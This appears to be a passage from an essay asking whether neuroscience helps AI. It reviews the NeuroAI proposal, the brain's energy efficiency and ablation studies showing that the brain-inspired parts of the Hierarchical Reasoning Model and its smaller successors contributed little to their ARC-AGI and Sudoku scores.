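The transformer is a more disputed case. Zador and colleagues say that attention in the brain "loosely inspired" attention-based networks, and the connection is very loose. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced the technique in 2014 because translation programs compressed a whole sentence into one fixed-size list of numbers, which worked badly for long sentences. Their program calculated how relevant each original word was to the next word of the translation and gave the relevant ones more weight. The transformer kept this calculation but dropped recurrence, the loops that feed a network's output back into it, so that graphics chips could process all the words of a training text at once. The brain is full of such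 loops, so dropping them made the design behind the most general AI systems less like a brain in at least one important way.

This record proves that studying the brain can help AI, but it can't show how often, because people remember the ideas that worked and nobody has counted the ones that didn't.

### The NeuroAI programme

Zador and colleagues want a large research effort in "NeuroAI" to find the principles of biological intelligence and use them in machines. The 27 authors include Bengio, LeCun and Konrad Kording, who evidently still thinks neuroscience can help AI, even after his microprocessor experiment.

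In the proposed "embodied Turing test", an artificial animal passes if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from a real one's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Researchers would start with worms and flies and work up to primates. The proposal rests on the idea that most of intelligence is the old, unconscious skill of dealing with the physical world, so the final step from animals to people would be fairly small.

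Language models proved major theorems in 2026, before any robot could match a squirrel. Abstract reasoning therefore did not require the animal route, although that route may still be a good way to develop physical skill. The test is open to Lenat's objection, because a robot squirrel might fail it by not scratching itself often enough. An engineer would learn more from measuring how well the robot jumps.

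The best argument for NeuroAI is efficiency. A human brain uses about 20 watts, while training GPT-3 took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for about 5,700 years. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because millions of people can use one trained model, while each brain has to be trained separately. But Zador and colleagues give specific reasons for the brain's low consumption. A neuron uses far more energy when it fires than when it is silent, and many cortical neurons may fire less than once a second on average. Chips that work with such sparse signals might save a lot of power, whatever program they run.

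Brains also learn from much less data. Some of this advantage is inherited, since animals are born with many of their skills or ready to acquire them quickly. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, which is far too little to list all the connections in a brain. The genome must therefore encode something more compact, such as rules for wiring neurons and for learning. If researchers could find those rules, they might not need to copy much else about the brain.

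Jeff Hawkins, another of the 27 authors, thinks he has found some of them. Hawkins founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later Numenta, which studies the cortex. His 2021 book *A Thousand Brains* proposes that the cortex contains about 150,000 similar columns, that each learns models of objects through movement, and that the columns combine their results by something like voting. Hawkins wants AI to use this arrangement but sees no need to reproduce every cell, or drives such as hunger and fear. In 2025 researchers on a project that grew out of Numenta described Monty, a program that learns to recognise household objects by moving a sensor over them. Monty's approach is an interesting way to learn from few examples, but it is still a long way from general AI.

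Other NeuroAI researchers study very different subjects. *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* reviews a workshop that the US National Institutes of Health held in November 2024. Talks covered the branches of neurons, brain cells that are not neurons, insects and digital models of the mouse cortex. Evelina Fedorenko's talk went in the opposite direction, treating language models as models of how the human brain processes language. With so many candidates, the field needs a way to find out which features of the brain help AI.

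### Testing the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

One brain-inspired program has had unusually thorough tests. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, described a network for solving puzzles that they based on the way different brain areas work at different speeds. They mentioned slow brain waves of 4 to 8 cycles a second and fast ones of 30 to 100. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has a slow module, meant for planning, and a fast module, meant for detailed calculation. It works as follows:

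1. The fast module updates its internal state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's current state.
2. The slow module updates once, using the fast module's result.
3. After two of these cycles, the program produces an answer.
4. An outer loop feeds the internal states back in, and the program tries to improve its answer. It can do this up to 16 times.

HRM has only 27 million weights, and its makers trained it on about 1,000 examples for each kind of puzzle. It scored 40.3% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the original version of François Chollet's coloured-grid puzzles. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5%.

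ARC Prize, which runs the ARC tests, then checked the result. Its paper *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM solved 32% of a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which the team considered impressive for such a small program, and scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. To find out why HRM did so well, the team changed one part at a time, a procedure called ablation.

They first replaced the fast and slow modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned it for the task and it used less computing. When each program had only one attempt at its answer, they did equally well.

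The outer loop mattered far more. A single round of improvement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. A program trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both were tested with only one pass.

HRM also relied heavily on training with the example grids from the tasks it would have to solve, though not with the answers to those tasks. When ARC Prize left all other tasks out of the training, the score dropped only from 41% to 31%. Each task had an identification number, and HRM learned which rule went with which number. It could not attempt a new task without more training, so it is a narrow system.

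Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. (Poggio also worked on the three levels with Marr.) They removed the slow module and made the fast one bigger. The simplified program did as well or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes.

These tests don't rule out a contribution from neuroscience, because Wang and colleagues also cite the brain's feedback connections and rhythms as inspiration for the outer loop and its training method. But as ARC Prize notes, an earlier design, the Universal Transformer, already had a similar loop, so nobody needed neuroscience to think of the loop.

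### The smaller model that followed

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) dropped the biological reasoning behind HRM's design and got better results, which suggests that this reasoning didn't explain HRM's success. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single small network with about 7 million weights. TRM keeps a current answer and working notes, improves the notes several times, then uses them to improve the answer.

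| Test | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public tasks | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public tasks | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Very hard Sudoku | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Large mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |

(The Sudoku score is from a version with 5 million weights.) Using two separate networks, as HRM did, lowered TRM's Sudoku score to 82.4%.

The training method made the biggest difference. Wang and colleagues had backpropagated errors through only the last step of each module instead of all the network's repeated steps, partly to save memory and partly because they considered it more biologically plausible. When Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM with this shortcut, its Sudoku score fell from 87.4% to 56.5%.

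Later results are slightly more mixed. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) compared models that have separate fast and slow modules with models of the same total size that use one shared module. Separate modules did slightly better on Sudoku and the Game of Life simulation, but worse on mazes and ARC-AGI-1. On arithmetic puzzles unlike those in training, backpropagating errors through half of the steps worked best, so more backpropagation is not always better.

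*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) merges TRM's notes and answer into a single state. Some parts of this state change quickly and others slowly, and the program reads its answer only from the slow parts. It scored 91.2% on Sudoku, compared with 81.9% when every part changed at the same speed. It also scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. Working at several speeds seems to help. HRM's makers took this idea from the brain, although engineers had already used it in neural networks for years.

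Brain-like hierarchy may also be useful in larger models. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that adding layers to TRM made it worse because it began to memorise its training puzzles. *Mela* (2026) brings back a hierarchy based on neuroscience to address this scaling problem.

All of these programs are puzzle solvers. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that TRM's accuracy fell to zero when researchers gave the model a blank or wrong identification number. TRM won the first-place paper award in that year's ARC competition, but ARC Prize (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a general language model, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The ablations are good evidence about why HRM worked but weak evidence about whether ideas from the brain could improve a system like Claude.

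### Simulation, inspiration and neural detail

None of these arguments shows that a faithful brain emulation would fail to think. If neurons work by computation, McCarthy's point about universality even makes emulation more plausible, because a digital computer can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. The objections to simulation as a route to general AI are the missing data and Lenat's point about wasted effort, since someone who doesn't know which features of the brain matter has to put great effort into copying all of them.

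The microprocessor experiment is evidence against taking inspiration from the brain, or at least against expecting it to be easy. The HRM tests show that even when researchers already have a brain-inspired idea, the part based on it may contribute very little, even if its biological story is convincing. Convolutional networks are a reason not to dismiss inspiration altogether, since they proved their value on real images.

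McCarthy's argument, Marr's levels and the comparison with aircraft count only against the view that AI research must start from neural detail. Hassabis and Hawkins can accept all three, because they want to borrow the brain's methods without copying most of its machinery. But researchers may be able to discover some of those methods only by studying the machinery. If brains learn from so little data because of something in the branches of their neurons, somebody will have to study those branches closely to find it, even if the AI system that uses the idea contains nothing like a neuron.
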